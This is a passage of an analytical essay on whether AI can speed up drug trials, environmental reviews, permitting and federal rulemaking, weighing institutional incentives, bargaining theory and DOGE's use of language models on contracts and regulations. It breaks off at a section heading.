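Finding patients takes longer than any of this. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Its author is an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers and so has a commercial interest in presenting recruitment as a problem. Software that reads medical records can find eligible patients sooner, but they still have to live near a trial site and agree to take part. If a 38-month Phase 3 trial spends 16 months enrolling, about 22 remain for treating and following the last patients and analysing the data, though this estimate is crude because the two figures come from different sets of trials.

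Gaps between trials, when no testing takes place, also delay drugs. They added up to about 17 months per drug in IQVIA's 2025 figures, as Drug Store News reported, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they have since grown by three months. Companies spend part of this time preparing for regulators, but they also lose time when they decide late which drugs to fund or when the next team isn't ready. The gaps now last longer than a typical FDA review, and the companies themselves cause much of the delay. If competition eliminates slow private committees, as Patel expects, it should do so here first, where a day can be worth $1 million. So far the gaps are getting longer, though no company yet has the advanced AI that Patel assumes.

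### Do better drugs make trials faster?

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work. The usual formula for the size of a trial lets us check how much a better drug would help. To compare the average result in two equal groups, each group needs n patients:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is how much patients differ from one another (the standard deviation), and δ is the difference the drug makes. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect.

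Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points, and patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15. Then σ/δ is 5, its square is 25, and n is 2 × 7.84 × 25, or 392 patients in each group. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points instead, σ/δ is 2.5, its square is 6.25, and n is 98, so doubling the effect cuts the trial to a quarter of its size.

If hospitals recruit at the same rate as before, finding a quarter of the patients takes a quarter of the time, which cuts enrolment from 16.3 months to about 4. Doing this in both Phase 2 and Phase 3 would save 24 months. To compare that with paperwork, suppose contracts and committees also delay each of the three phases by 167 days, the median that Ratnayake and colleagues cite from a survey of 61 North American cancer centres.

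| Change | Months to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 1 |
| Instant FDA review | 101 | 1.16 |
| Instant review, contracts and committees | 84 | 1.39 |
| A drug with twice the effect | 93 | 1.26 |
| All of these together | 60 | 1.95 |

The sums mix averages from different sources. They also assume that nothing useful happens while a hospital negotiates a contract, so they overstate how much time perfect paperwork would save. Even so, they support Amodei's main point, since weak drugs cause nearly as much delay as paperwork does. They give less support to his estimate that a drug could take about a year from start to finish, because five years remain even with every change in the table. About half of that is laboratory work, which advanced AI might shorten a lot. The other half is mostly giving people the drug and waiting.

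Ruxandra Teslo, who wrote the reply to Amodei in Asimov Press, uses osteoporosis drugs to show why the waiting persists. Their effects in people are unusually easy to predict, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause. About 84 per cent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent for all diseases. Yet only two candidates are left in late-stage development. A trial has to show that the drug reduces fractures, which are rare, so it needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

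A stronger drug would shrink such a trial only up to a point. If today's drug prevents half of all fractures, a perfect one can prevent only twice as many. Safety testing also sets a minimum size. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

Some of the delay in drug trials comes from rules about evidence rather than from biology. A trial could measure bone density, which changes long before anyone breaks a hip, instead of waiting for fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get this measure accepted. The data was scattered among companies, hardly anyone wanted to pay for a result that every competitor could use, and the official procedure was long and obscure. AI could have analysed the data quickly once somebody had collected it.

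Brown and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much such rules matter. Drugs that won accelerated approval, for which the FDA accepts an early sign of benefit, reached the market 3.0 years sooner than others. That is slightly more than the table's figure for abolishing all the paperwork. The rule may not account for the whole difference, because the FDA reserves this route for serious diseases. The early sign can also mislead, since a tumour may shrink without the patient living longer. Disagreements over how much of that risk to accept are about aims as well as facts.

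AI has so far helped more with choosing drugs than with testing them. IQVIA (2026) reports higher success rates among small companies built around AI, but no effect on the overall speed of development. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that only 8.5 per cent of candidates get from the laboratory to the market, so fewer failures would be a large gain. More drugs would reach the market each year, though each would still take about as long to develop.

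### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and Moderna had a design for its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. Moderna and Pfizer both began their large trials on 27 July. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied to the FDA on 20 November. The FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine emergency authorisation on 11 December but did not fully approve it until August 2021.

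The Covid vaccine makers saved most of the time by overlapping the trial phases, starting the large trials while they were still following people from the small ones. Moderna and others also built up production early, with money from Operation Warp Speed. Normally a company waits for each result because it doesn't want to waste money on a failure. The FDA reviewed Pfizer's application in three weeks by giving it priority over nearly everything else, which it couldn't do for every drug at once.

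Other steps took as long as usual. People had to wait three or four weeks between doses. Enough of them then had to catch the virus naturally to show a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups, and the FDA wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after the second dose. Even though the vaccines prevented about 95 per cent of cases, the trials enrolled about 30,000 and 44,000 people, because few people fall ill in any one month.

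A challenge trial would have removed the wait for natural infections, which lasted from late July to early November. But Pfizer did not have two months of safety data until mid-November, so running a challenge trial alongside the large one would have saved very little time unless the FDA had also asked for less follow-up. To save the months Shulman hopes for, researchers would have had to infect vaccinated volunteers by early summer, with a strain and dose they already understood. British scientists first gave volunteers the virus in March 2021.

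Amodei thinks approval should arguably have taken about two months. If those months began with the first injection in March, there would have been one month after Moderna's second dose to show that the vaccine was safe and effective. A government could accept more risk in return for speed, and in a pandemic it might be right to, but an AI that read the files faster would not make the evidence stronger.

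### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act requires American federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The most demanding kind of study is an environmental impact statement. For statements finished in 2024, the median time from the announcement of the review to the final document was 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Some statements do take six years, as Cato complains, and 15 of the 1,903 since 2010 took between 13 and 14 years. About 99 per cent of reviews need only a shorter study, or just a check that the project is of a harmless type.

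Nobody knows how much of the 2.2 years is paperwork, because agencies have not kept consistent records of when work on a statement stopped, or whether they were waiting for the developer, Congress or opponents in the neighbourhood. The council, a White House office, therefore included the pauses in its figure. It found that agencies took a median of 2.8 months to issue a decision after the final statement, although the rules require them to wait only 30 days. The study was complete by then, so writing it faster would not have shortened this wait.

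The length of the documents is also a poor guide to delay. The median statement shrank from 490 pages in 2016 to 312 in 2019, the shortest on record, according to the R Street Institute (2021). Yet the statements issued in 2019 had taken a median of 3.6 years, longer than in any year since. By 2024 the median time had fallen by nearly 40 per cent, before agencies had much AI to help them. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, but many of the 2024 statements were already under way by then, and the council doesn't claim to know what caused the fall.

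Lawsuits add to the delay. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University studied 355 large energy and transport projects with impact statements and found that opponents had challenged 28 per cent of them in court, and nearly two thirds of the solar projects. R Street found that the Forest Service and other agencies with quick reviews were 1.4 times as likely to face a lawsuit as the rest, and that longer preparation was associated with more agency victories in court. Agencies differ in other ways, so longer reviews may not protect them. But if they do, an agency that uses AI to finish a year early could lose that year in court.

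PermitAI, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is building for the US Department of Energy, searches thousands of old environmental reviews and helps officials sort public comments. That should save a lot of reading, but the council's figures don't show how long the reading takes now, so they can't be used to estimate how many months the tool would save.

The British government has tested a tool called Extract that turns old planning maps and documents into usable data. In trials with councils, it took about three minutes to process a record, which takes a person one to two hours. But most people who want to extend their kitchen are waiting for a planning officer or committee to decide their application, which Extract doesn't do.

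### Virginia's 80 per cent and a Supreme Court ruling

PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that Virginia used AI agents to scan regulatory documents, cut permit processing times by nearly 80%, and find more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. But scanning regulations is a different job from processing permits. Finding a redundant rule in the state code doesn't speed up anyone's application until officials repeal the rule and change the form.

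The timing also counts against giving AI most of the credit. In 2022, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered agencies to start cutting their regulatory requirements by a quarter. Virginia then put the progress of permit applications online, so applicants and the governor could see which office was holding a file. The order to have AI agents review the regulations came only in July 2025. Public tracking puts pressure on officials by making delays embarrassing, and it depends more on a database than on AI.

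The headline figure of 80 per cent doesn't show how much each of the three causes contributed. To separate them, Virginia would have to publish the processing times for each type of permit before tracking began, between then and the introduction of AI, and afterwards. It would also matter whether those times include the periods when applicants are correcting mistakes. Until then, the claim is evidence that a determined governor can speed up permits a great deal, but only weak evidence about AI.

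In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what federal environmental reviews must cover, a change that required no new technology. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal railway board had approved the line after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court threw out the approval, partly because the board had not said enough about the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects like these, and that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to cover.

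In the terms of Amdahl's law, an AI tool speeds up one step of a review by making each page faster to write, while the ruling removes part of the work. It makes many pages unnecessary and gives officials less reason to add more in case a judge asks for them. If reviews are long because officials fear lawsuits, the ruling could easily save more time than the software.

The ruling may also make it harder for people who live beside a refinery on the Gulf Coast to make the government consider them before it approves a railway in Utah, as they could under the old interpretation. Whether it removed red tape or a protection depends on whether studying the effects on them ever did them any good.

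### What "main obstacle" can mean

Whether institutions are the main obstacle to new drugs depends on whether the trials count as institutional delay. Contracts, committees and the FDA's review take about 28 per cent of the ten years in the calculation above. Including the trials, because the law requires them, raises the share to almost three quarters. But most of that time is spent finding out whether the drug works, which a careful company would want to know even if no regulator required it.

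The table shows no single bottleneck in drug development. No one change makes it even one and a half times as fast, and making all of them gives the largest gain. For environmental reviews, the records are too poor to rank the causes of delay. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends regulation, concludes that reviews are rarely the primary cause of a project's delay, while the Cato Institute thinks they severely restrict construction. Neither has figures that separate the time officials spend reviewing a project from the time developers spend looking for money.

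Paperwork is therefore probably not the main obstacle to new drugs. The standard of proof is a more plausible candidate, because accelerated approval and the pandemic both suggest that demanding less evidence, or letting companies gather it sooner, can save years. Supporters of these changes are arguing that patients should take more risk, and they would still have to persuade others of that even with better software.

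## Whether incentives, careers and vetoes yield to intelligence

People who want regulators to accept more risk have to persuade officials who will take the blame if something goes wrong. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, an essay from January 2025, argues that intelligence probably won't help much with this. AI may well have creative ideas for fixing American health care or the way the Pentagon buys weapons, but people have had such ideas for decades, and the essay concludes that the real problem is a lack of political will.

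"Lack of political will" is a vague name for several different obstacles. An official may be afraid, an industry may be defending its income, or the people who would lose from a reform may not believe anyone will compensate them. Better knowledge removes some of these obstacles but has little effect on others.

### An official's two kinds of error

Officials who approve drugs usually get into trouble for letting a harmful one through, not for holding a good one back. The political scientist Kent Weaver described the general pattern in a 1986 article on blame avoidance, arguing that politicians care more about escaping blame than about earning credit because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

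A simple calculation shows what this does to a decision. Let q be the chance that the drug is harmful, a the penalty the official expects for approving a harmful drug, and d the penalty for holding back a good one. Approving the drug is the safer choice for the official only if

q × a < (1 − q) × d, which is the same as q < d / (a + d)

If the official's penalty for approving a harmful drug equals the penalty for refusing a good one, the official approves any drug that is more likely to be good than harmful. If the first penalty is 20 times the second, the official approves a drug only when its chance of being harmful is below 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. The official then refuses a drug with a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, even if patients would lose as much from missing a good drug as from taking a harmful one.

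Better information can change this decision without changing the penalties. If an AI system shows that the chance of harm is 1 per cent, the official has good reason to approve the drug, but if it only lowers the estimate to 7 per cent, the official still refuses. With perfect knowledge there would be no conflict, because nobody is punished for approving a drug that turns out to be good. Excessive caution is therefore partly a problem of ignorance, which intelligence can reduce. However good the analysis, though, some ignorance remains until enough patients have taken the drug.

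AI could also change the penalties. If every application came with a public estimate of how many patients would die during each month of delay, journalists could hold the official responsible for waiting. If that made the penalty for delay, d, five times as large, the limit would rise from 5 to 20 per cent. Shulman's claim that trusted advice gives officials cover concerns the other penalty, a, which falls if people accept that following the advice was reasonable.

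AI advice protects an official from blame only if the minister, judge and newspaper editor who later look into the case trust it too, and they will be looking at a case that went wrong. If a reliable system gives each of a hundred drugs a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, one of them probably will be, and the official who approved it will depend on people taking the other 99 into account. Advice also doesn't protect an official who skips a legally required study, who can lose in court even after correctly predicting its result.

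Sometimes both sides of a dispute want advice mainly to defend themselves. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, companies and interest groups use their comments mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. Agencies therefore settle most of a rule before they ask for comments, and write their replies with the judge in mind. If both sides had better AI, the comments would contain stronger legal arguments and the replies would be more thorough, but nobody would be more willing to change the rule. Many participants in these disputes would act the same way even if they knew the truth, so better advice would not change what they do.

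### Small groups with a lot to lose

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can often defeat a much larger one. Suppose a complicated tax rule costs each of 40 million households $20 a year in advisers' fees, and the $800 million goes to 20,000 advisers, who receive $40,000 each. No household will spend a weekend fighting over $20, especially since it would benefit from repeal even if it did nothing. Each adviser, however, has good reason to pay for a lobbyist, so the rule survives even though everyone understands how it works.

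An April 2026 essay on the economics website Econlib applies Olson's later work to AI. Olson thought that countries accumulate groups like the tax advisers during long periods of stability, and that historically it took a catastrophe, such as the defeat of Germany and Japan in the Second World War, to remove them. The essay expresses hope that AI could do this peacefully. If software handled Germany's tax code at a fraction of the cost, advisers would lose the income they use to lobby against simpler taxes.

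The essay then gives a good reason for doubt, which is that the advisers will see this coming and can lobby now for a law that makes an AI-prepared tax return invalid until a certified professional has approved it. They would probably say the law protects taxpayers' data. Another problem, which the essay doesn't mention, is that if free software made a complicated tax code painless, ordinary taxpayers would have even less reason to demand a simple one. AI could therefore remove the burden of a bad rule while leaving the rule in place.

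Elizabeth Skerry of the advocacy group Public Citizen has very different politics but describes the same obstacle. Public Citizen wants more regulation and opposes using AI to write it. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) argues that agencies don't need AI to tell them what to regulate, because their biggest difficulty is corporate and political opposition to finishing the rules they have already started.

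AI could also strengthen the larger group. An AI agent acting for each household could notice the $20, find the other households and organise a campaign at almost no cost. This would remove the weekend of work but not the temptation to let others pay. The agents could use conditional pledges, in which each household gives $1 only if ten million others do the same. That should help a lot, but a household that expects the campaign to reach its target anyway would still do better by not pledging.

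### Paying the losers

If a reform creates more gains than losses, the winners can in principle pay the losers to accept it. The economist Ronald Coase made this idea famous in 1960, arguing that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, people will trade until no further deal could benefit them all. He knew that real bargaining is costly, and he wanted economists to study these transaction costs.

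Suppose a developer would gain $2 million from building a block of flats, and 100 neighbours would each lose $12,000 in light and quiet, or $1.2 million in total. Any payment between those two totals could leave everyone better off. But if lawyers charge $10,000 for each neighbour's agreement, the contracts cost $1 million. That is more than the $800,000 there is to share, so the neighbours object at the planning meeting instead.

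Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), argues that AI could remove most of this cost. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences in detail and negotiates for them. Work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might then cost pennies. For example, if a child with asthma lived on a street, a delivery lorry's agent would either pay the residents a fee for clean air or choose another route. The agents would drop the fee if a neighbour needed to get to hospital.

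*The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter published by America's National Bureau of Economic Research, predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs in digital markets. The British research agency ARIA has a programme on agents that negotiate and verify for people, and its thesis, by Obadia (2026), describes AI as already "collapsing" these costs. But a shopper and a shop both want to trade, whereas a neighbour who likes the street as it is would rather not negotiate with a developer at all.

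Krier accepts that somebody must first decide who has which rights. In the example, the flats get built whether the neighbours have a right to stop them or the developer has a right to build, but the neighbours receive at least $1.2 million in the first case and nothing in the second. So easy bargaining can settle how the land is used, but not who should be richer afterwards. Krier leaves that to courts and elections, and says equal votes, not willingness to pay, should decide matters such as a community's values.

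### What people hide when they bargain

Even if negotiating took no time or money, worthwhile deals could still fail. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about a buyer and a seller who each know what a property is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to the other. When it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens if both sides take part voluntarily and no outsider adds money.

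Suppose that a plot of land is worth v to a developer and c to its owner, and that each figure is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. A deal is worthwhile whenever v is larger than c. With g for the gap between them, in millions of dollars, the average gain if every worthwhile deal went through would be

∫ g(1 − g) dg from 0 to 1 = 1/6, or about $167,000

The factor (1 − g) is there because large gaps are rarer than small ones. The best possible procedure completes a deal only when the gap is at least a quarter of a million dollars, so the average gain is

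∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64, or about $141,000

In one procedure that achieves this, both sides submit sealed prices, and the plot sells at the midpoint if the developer's price is higher. A developer who values the plot at $800,000 does best to bid about $617,000, and an owner who values it at $600,000 does best to ask for $650,000. The sale fails, even though it would have produced a gain of $200,000. Smarter agents would not fix this, because each side is already making its best bid.

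This loss is tolerable. The procedure fails to complete 44 per cent of worthwhile deals, but those are the deals with the least to gain, so it still secures 84 per cent of the possible gain. Lawyers and planning meetings may well waste more than the remaining 16 per cent today. With two parties, then, the theorem limits Krier's proposal only slightly.

Projects that need many people's consent are much harder. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the chance of agreement can shrink towards zero as the number of people grows, even when the project is almost certainly worthwhile. For example, suppose a new railway would earn its company $14 million but impose losses on 1,000 homeowners, ranging evenly from zero to $20,000 and totalling about $10 million. One claim among a thousand hardly affects whether the railway gets built, so every owner has a reason to claim nearly $20,000.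 Paying all those claims would cost about $20 million, which is more than the company would gain, so it gives up.

Krier anticipates such hold-outs. He suggests that homeowners join a bargaining club, where each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software combines the entries into a single offer. Everyone receives the same price, so exaggerating doesn't raise an owner's own payment. But if every member must be satisfied, the price has to reach the most that any member truly requires, close to $20,000. If the club settles for $14,000 each, the 300 or so owners who would lose more than that are worse off. Krier would also charge people a regular fee based on the price they claim, and make a group that blocks a project pay for the benefits others lose. These measures could work by weakening the owners' veto, but somebody would have to get the owners to accept that change.

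The owners might agree if someone asked them early enough. The theorems assume people already know what they stand to lose when they decide whether to take part. A town could set up a club years before anyone proposed a railway, when most members could expect to gain from some projects and lose from others. People who already know they value quiet more than most would be the hardest to recruit.

AI could also get around the theorems by making private valuations verifiable. An agent that had observed its owner for years might be able to prove how much she would really lose, so her valuation would no longer be hidden. Owners with large losses would gladly provide this proof. Refusing would then look suspicious, so most of the others might end up revealing their figures too. But the owner controls what the agent observes. Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove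 a statement without revealing the underlying data. Such a proof could show that the agent calculated correctly, but not that the owner was sincere in what she told it, even if she had complained about trains for a year.

### Promises that rulers can't make binding

The economist Daron Acemoglu asked in a 2003 paper, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, why societies don't bargain their way out of harmful policies. He argued that private deals rely on courts to enforce them, but no authority above the state can enforce a deal with the people who run it.

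Suppose a ruler earns $10 million a year from an import monopoly that costs the country $100 million. The citizens could offer him $20 million a year to end it, and everyone would gain. But if he gives up power, the next government has no reason to keep paying him. If he stays in power, he can take the money and bring the monopoly back. Both sides understand this, so the monopoly survives. Better forecasts would only make them more certain that the other side would cheat.

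Krier admits that the sovereign can always go back on a deal. He replies that public records of every negotiation would make it harder to steal or take bribes unnoticed, and that automated auditing would strengthen the institutions that hold rulers to account. These measures would help where rulers depend on secrecy, but less where a government breaks its promise openly, as governments often do after an election, because voters can already see it.

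AI would have to supply a way to make promises hard to break. Sometimes paying people in advance can do this without AI. If the workers at Fukuyama's water authority had their compensation in the bank before the new machines arrived, they wouldn't need to trust the finance minister. This doesn't work for a promise about future laws, because the compensation can't be paid before the law exists. Software that controlled the treasury and that no minister could override would make such a promise credible, but it would also prevent voters from changing the policy.

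### Careers in research

Scientists also answer to people who can stop their work. Committees decide which projects get grants, other scientists review papers before journals publish them, and universities promote scientists largely for their published papers. Each decision depends on colleagues who may have built their careers on an older theory.

A young biologist with five years to earn a permanent job can choose a safe project that will almost certainly produce papers, or an ambitious one with a 10 per cent chance of an important discovery. If she learns from an AI system that the real chance is 20 per cent, she will still choose the safe project, because the ambitious one would end her career four times out of five. But if AI lets her try ten separate ideas in those five years, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This changes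 her incentives without any change to the university's rules. It works for ideas that she can test on a computer, and much less well for those that need five years of experiments on mice.

Changing the rules can also work without new technology. In a 2011 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two groups of accomplished American life scientists. One had long-term funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, and the other had ordinary government grants with shorter deadlines. The first group produced many more heavily cited papers. The institute chooses its scientists carefully, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the funding from the quality of the scientists, but the researchers matched the groups to reduce that problem.

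AI might improve peer review, which is inconsistent. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same 166 papers to two separate committees, and the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. One AI reviewer used everywhere would be more consistent, but an author with an unusual idea could no longer find a more sympathetic reader at another journal.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper for ICML, another leading AI conference, extends the argument to alignment research. This research tries to ensure that AI systems act as people intend, and AI developers have proposed that AI should do much of it. Some researchers and forecasters go further and assume that such research is limited mainly by how capable the AI is, so that it will speed up just as the systems become more dangerous. They expect most of the work to happen in a critical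 period of 6 to 12 months. The paper calls this view a mistake, because useful progress depends on building institutional capacity, and names structural barriers as the principal bottleneck.

This is a serious concern because if a laboratory takes three months to decide whether it can trust a result and build on it, it gets only two rounds in six months, however quickly the AI works. But the paper is a position paper and doesn't measure how large the barriers are. AI companies can also change their own procedures, as Anthropic did with its code reviews. The paper's argument is therefore a better reason to build the capacity in advance than to predict that AI will do little for alignment.

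### DOGE and the veterans' contracts

The Trump administration's attempts to cut rules with AI are a practical test of these arguments, though only for today's systems. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led until May 2025, used AI on both contracts and regulations.

Early in 2025, Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program asked a language model whether each contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it, and marked more than 2,000 as munchable. ProPublica obtained the program and reported in June 2025 that it read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little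 as $35,000.

By the time of the report, the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. Staff were supposed to review the recommendations, so the program may not have caused every cancellation. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should simply run his code and follow its recommendations.

The federal government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, without a public hearing, as long as it pays the contractor what it owes. Few people outside the department could therefore stop a bad recommendation. This lack of vetoes allowed AI to speed up the process, but it also meant that an error could affect a cancer laboratory before anyone noticed.

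### DOGE and the federal rulebook

A DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025 proposed using AI to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them by the first anniversary of the president's inauguration, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Public Citizen's *WaPo: DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. The National CIO Review's *Federal Deregulation Accelerates with DOGE's New AI-Powered System* adds that agencies were to finish their reviews by 1 September, and that DOGE put the savings at up to $3.3 trillion a year. That is more than a tenth of the American economy, which is hard to believe as the saving from cutting rules that are said to serve no purpose.

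Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* describes DOGE's use of SweetREX, a tool created by a third-year economics undergraduate that ran mainly on Google's Gemini model. DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations, and reportedly to write all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain why in writing.

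That requirement addressed blame avoidance directly. Keeping a rule had once been the safest choice for an official, but now she had to do extra work and put her name to an objection, while agreeing with the software required neither. This probably sped up the reviews, but it also gave officials a reason to let bad recommendations through along with good ones, and some were bad. A housing department employee told the Washington Post that the tool had made several errors, including flagging correctly worded rules as departures from the law.

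An agency that accepts a recommendation to repeal a rule must still follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which normally requires it to publish the proposed repeal, invite comments, answer the significant ones and explain its decision. The Supreme Court held in 1983, in a case about car safety, that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to remove a rule just as it does to create one. Courts can strike down a decision they find "arbitrary" or "capricious". Federal agencies issue roughly 3,000 final rules a year, so to repeal 100,000 regulations in a year at that rate, each final rule would have to repeal more than 30.

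Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reported that the administration was also saving time without AI by repeatedly skipping the comment stage. In one case, the president relaxed the limits on water flow in showerheads after declaring that no comments were necessary. Skipping comments saves more time than any drafting tool, but it gives opponents another reason to sue.

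Repeals on the planned scale had not happened by the deadline of 20 January 2026. In November 2025, the head of the federal personnel office had told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. The effort produced some repeals, so the tool may have saved staff a lot of reading and drafting, but it did not remove the requirement to give the public reasons for repeals.

### Rules drafted with a language model

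In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write new rules with Gemini. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues that they wanted rules that were "good enough" and didn't need them to be perfect or even very good.

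More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration in December, where the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would become law. Mike Horton, the department's former acting head of AI, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

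The 30-day target covers only the first stage. White House officials must still review the draft, the public must have time to comment, and the department must respond to the comments. If a court later finds mistakes in the faster draft, the department may have to start again.

Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies should avoid using AI wherever checking the answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check whether the model has understood one court case, but checking its claim that a rule is consistent with every relevant case means researching the whole question again. By this test, Gemini could help a great deal with research and with improving a draft, but Ascher is extremely sceptical of automating most of the job. The test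 depends on how often models make mistakes, so a more reliable model would justify less checking.

Agencies also use AI to read the public's comments on proposed rules. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from August that the transportation department has AI agents sort comments by topic and detect their tone. A tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention classifies each commenter as supporting or opposing the proposal. Counting supporters leaves out much of what an agency needs, because it has to answer a significant objection even if only one person raised it. Ascher suggests testing such tools on old rules, for which staff have already read the comments and know which ones mattered.

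Lawyers disagree about how much a court would need to know about the software. *FAR from the APA*, whose two authors work at the Center for Progressive Reform, argues that agencies should at least find out how a model was trained, in case training gave it prejudices that the law forbids officials to consider. The usual commercial software contracts don't give the government a right to that information. But courts rarely ask what shaped a human official's opinions. They look at the reasons and evidence the agency gives. They may well treat software the same way, in which case the quality of the agency's explanation would matter more than the training data.

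The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2026) AI policy, dated 26 August, requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate AI results used in a final document. Under the policy, prompts and outputs are to be destroyed after seven days unless staff have moved them into the official records. Ascher wants reviewers to see the prompts, because an AI asked for arguments in favour of a repeal will produce them whether or not the repeal is a good idea. A colleague could check the prompts within the week, but they might no longer exist when a judge hears the case a year later.

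Skerry recounts that Student Defense, a student advocacy group, sued the Department of Education in October 2025 to make the government disclose how much it uses AI in rulemaking. In August 2026, former federal officials were warning that courts might overturn rules made with AI, so the legal risk was still a prediction. The transportation department will need experienced lawyers to reduce that risk, but it had lost more than 100 of them between the president's return to office and the publication of ProPublica's report.

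## Whether faster offices only attract more work

The people who deal with an office can use AI, as can its staff. A department that uses AI to sort public comments may find that AI also wrote many of them, and a benefit office that speeds up may receive more claims. Amdahl's law does not account for this extra work.

Friction, meaning the time, money and effort it takes to get a decision from an institution, keeps many people from asking for one. Suppose a refused allowance is worth £600 and an appeal has a 20 per cent chance of success, so appealing is worth £120 on average. Someone who would need two days off work to write the appeal probably won't bother, but if a chatbot can draft it in ten minutes, they have little reason not to send it.

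Tom Loosemore, a consultant who advises governments, describes a small test of this in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*. He asked an AI agent whether the council tax band of his house was fair. It told him that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested what to do next. Loosemore stopped it there, but he believes that for about 12p it would have gathered the evidence and written and submitted an appeal, which might still have failed.

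In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that making help harder to get can direct it to those who need it most, since people who will queue an hour for a free meal are probably hungry. But a 30-page form can screen out the people who most need a benefit, because they are often bad at filling in forms.

### Why a bigger office can have a longer queue

If cases arrive at random and vary randomly in how long they take, a standard formula gives the average time a case spends in a single-queue office, including the time someone spends working on it:

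average time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of cases the office can handle in a week. The gap between this rate and the number of cases arriving each week matters because spare capacity clears the backlog after a busy day. The table starts with an office that can handle 100 cases a week and receives 90, then shows what happens if AI raises its capacity to 150.

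| Capacity per week | Arrivals per week | Average time in weeks | Cases in the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 150 | 90 | 0.017 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 140 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 150 | 145 | 0.2 | 29 |
| 150 | 150 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

With no extra applicants, each case takes a sixth as long as it did before AI. With 50 more applicants a week, it takes as long as before, and with 55 more, it takes twice as long. But the office in that row also decides 55 more cases every week, so it is worse than the old one only if those cases didn't deserve a decision.

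Longer applications can cause as much delay as extra ones. If each case in the original office takes 10 per cent more work, capacity falls from 100 to about 91 cases a week. The average time then rises from 0.1 weeks to 1.1, even with the same number of applications.

### The evidence for agentic flooding

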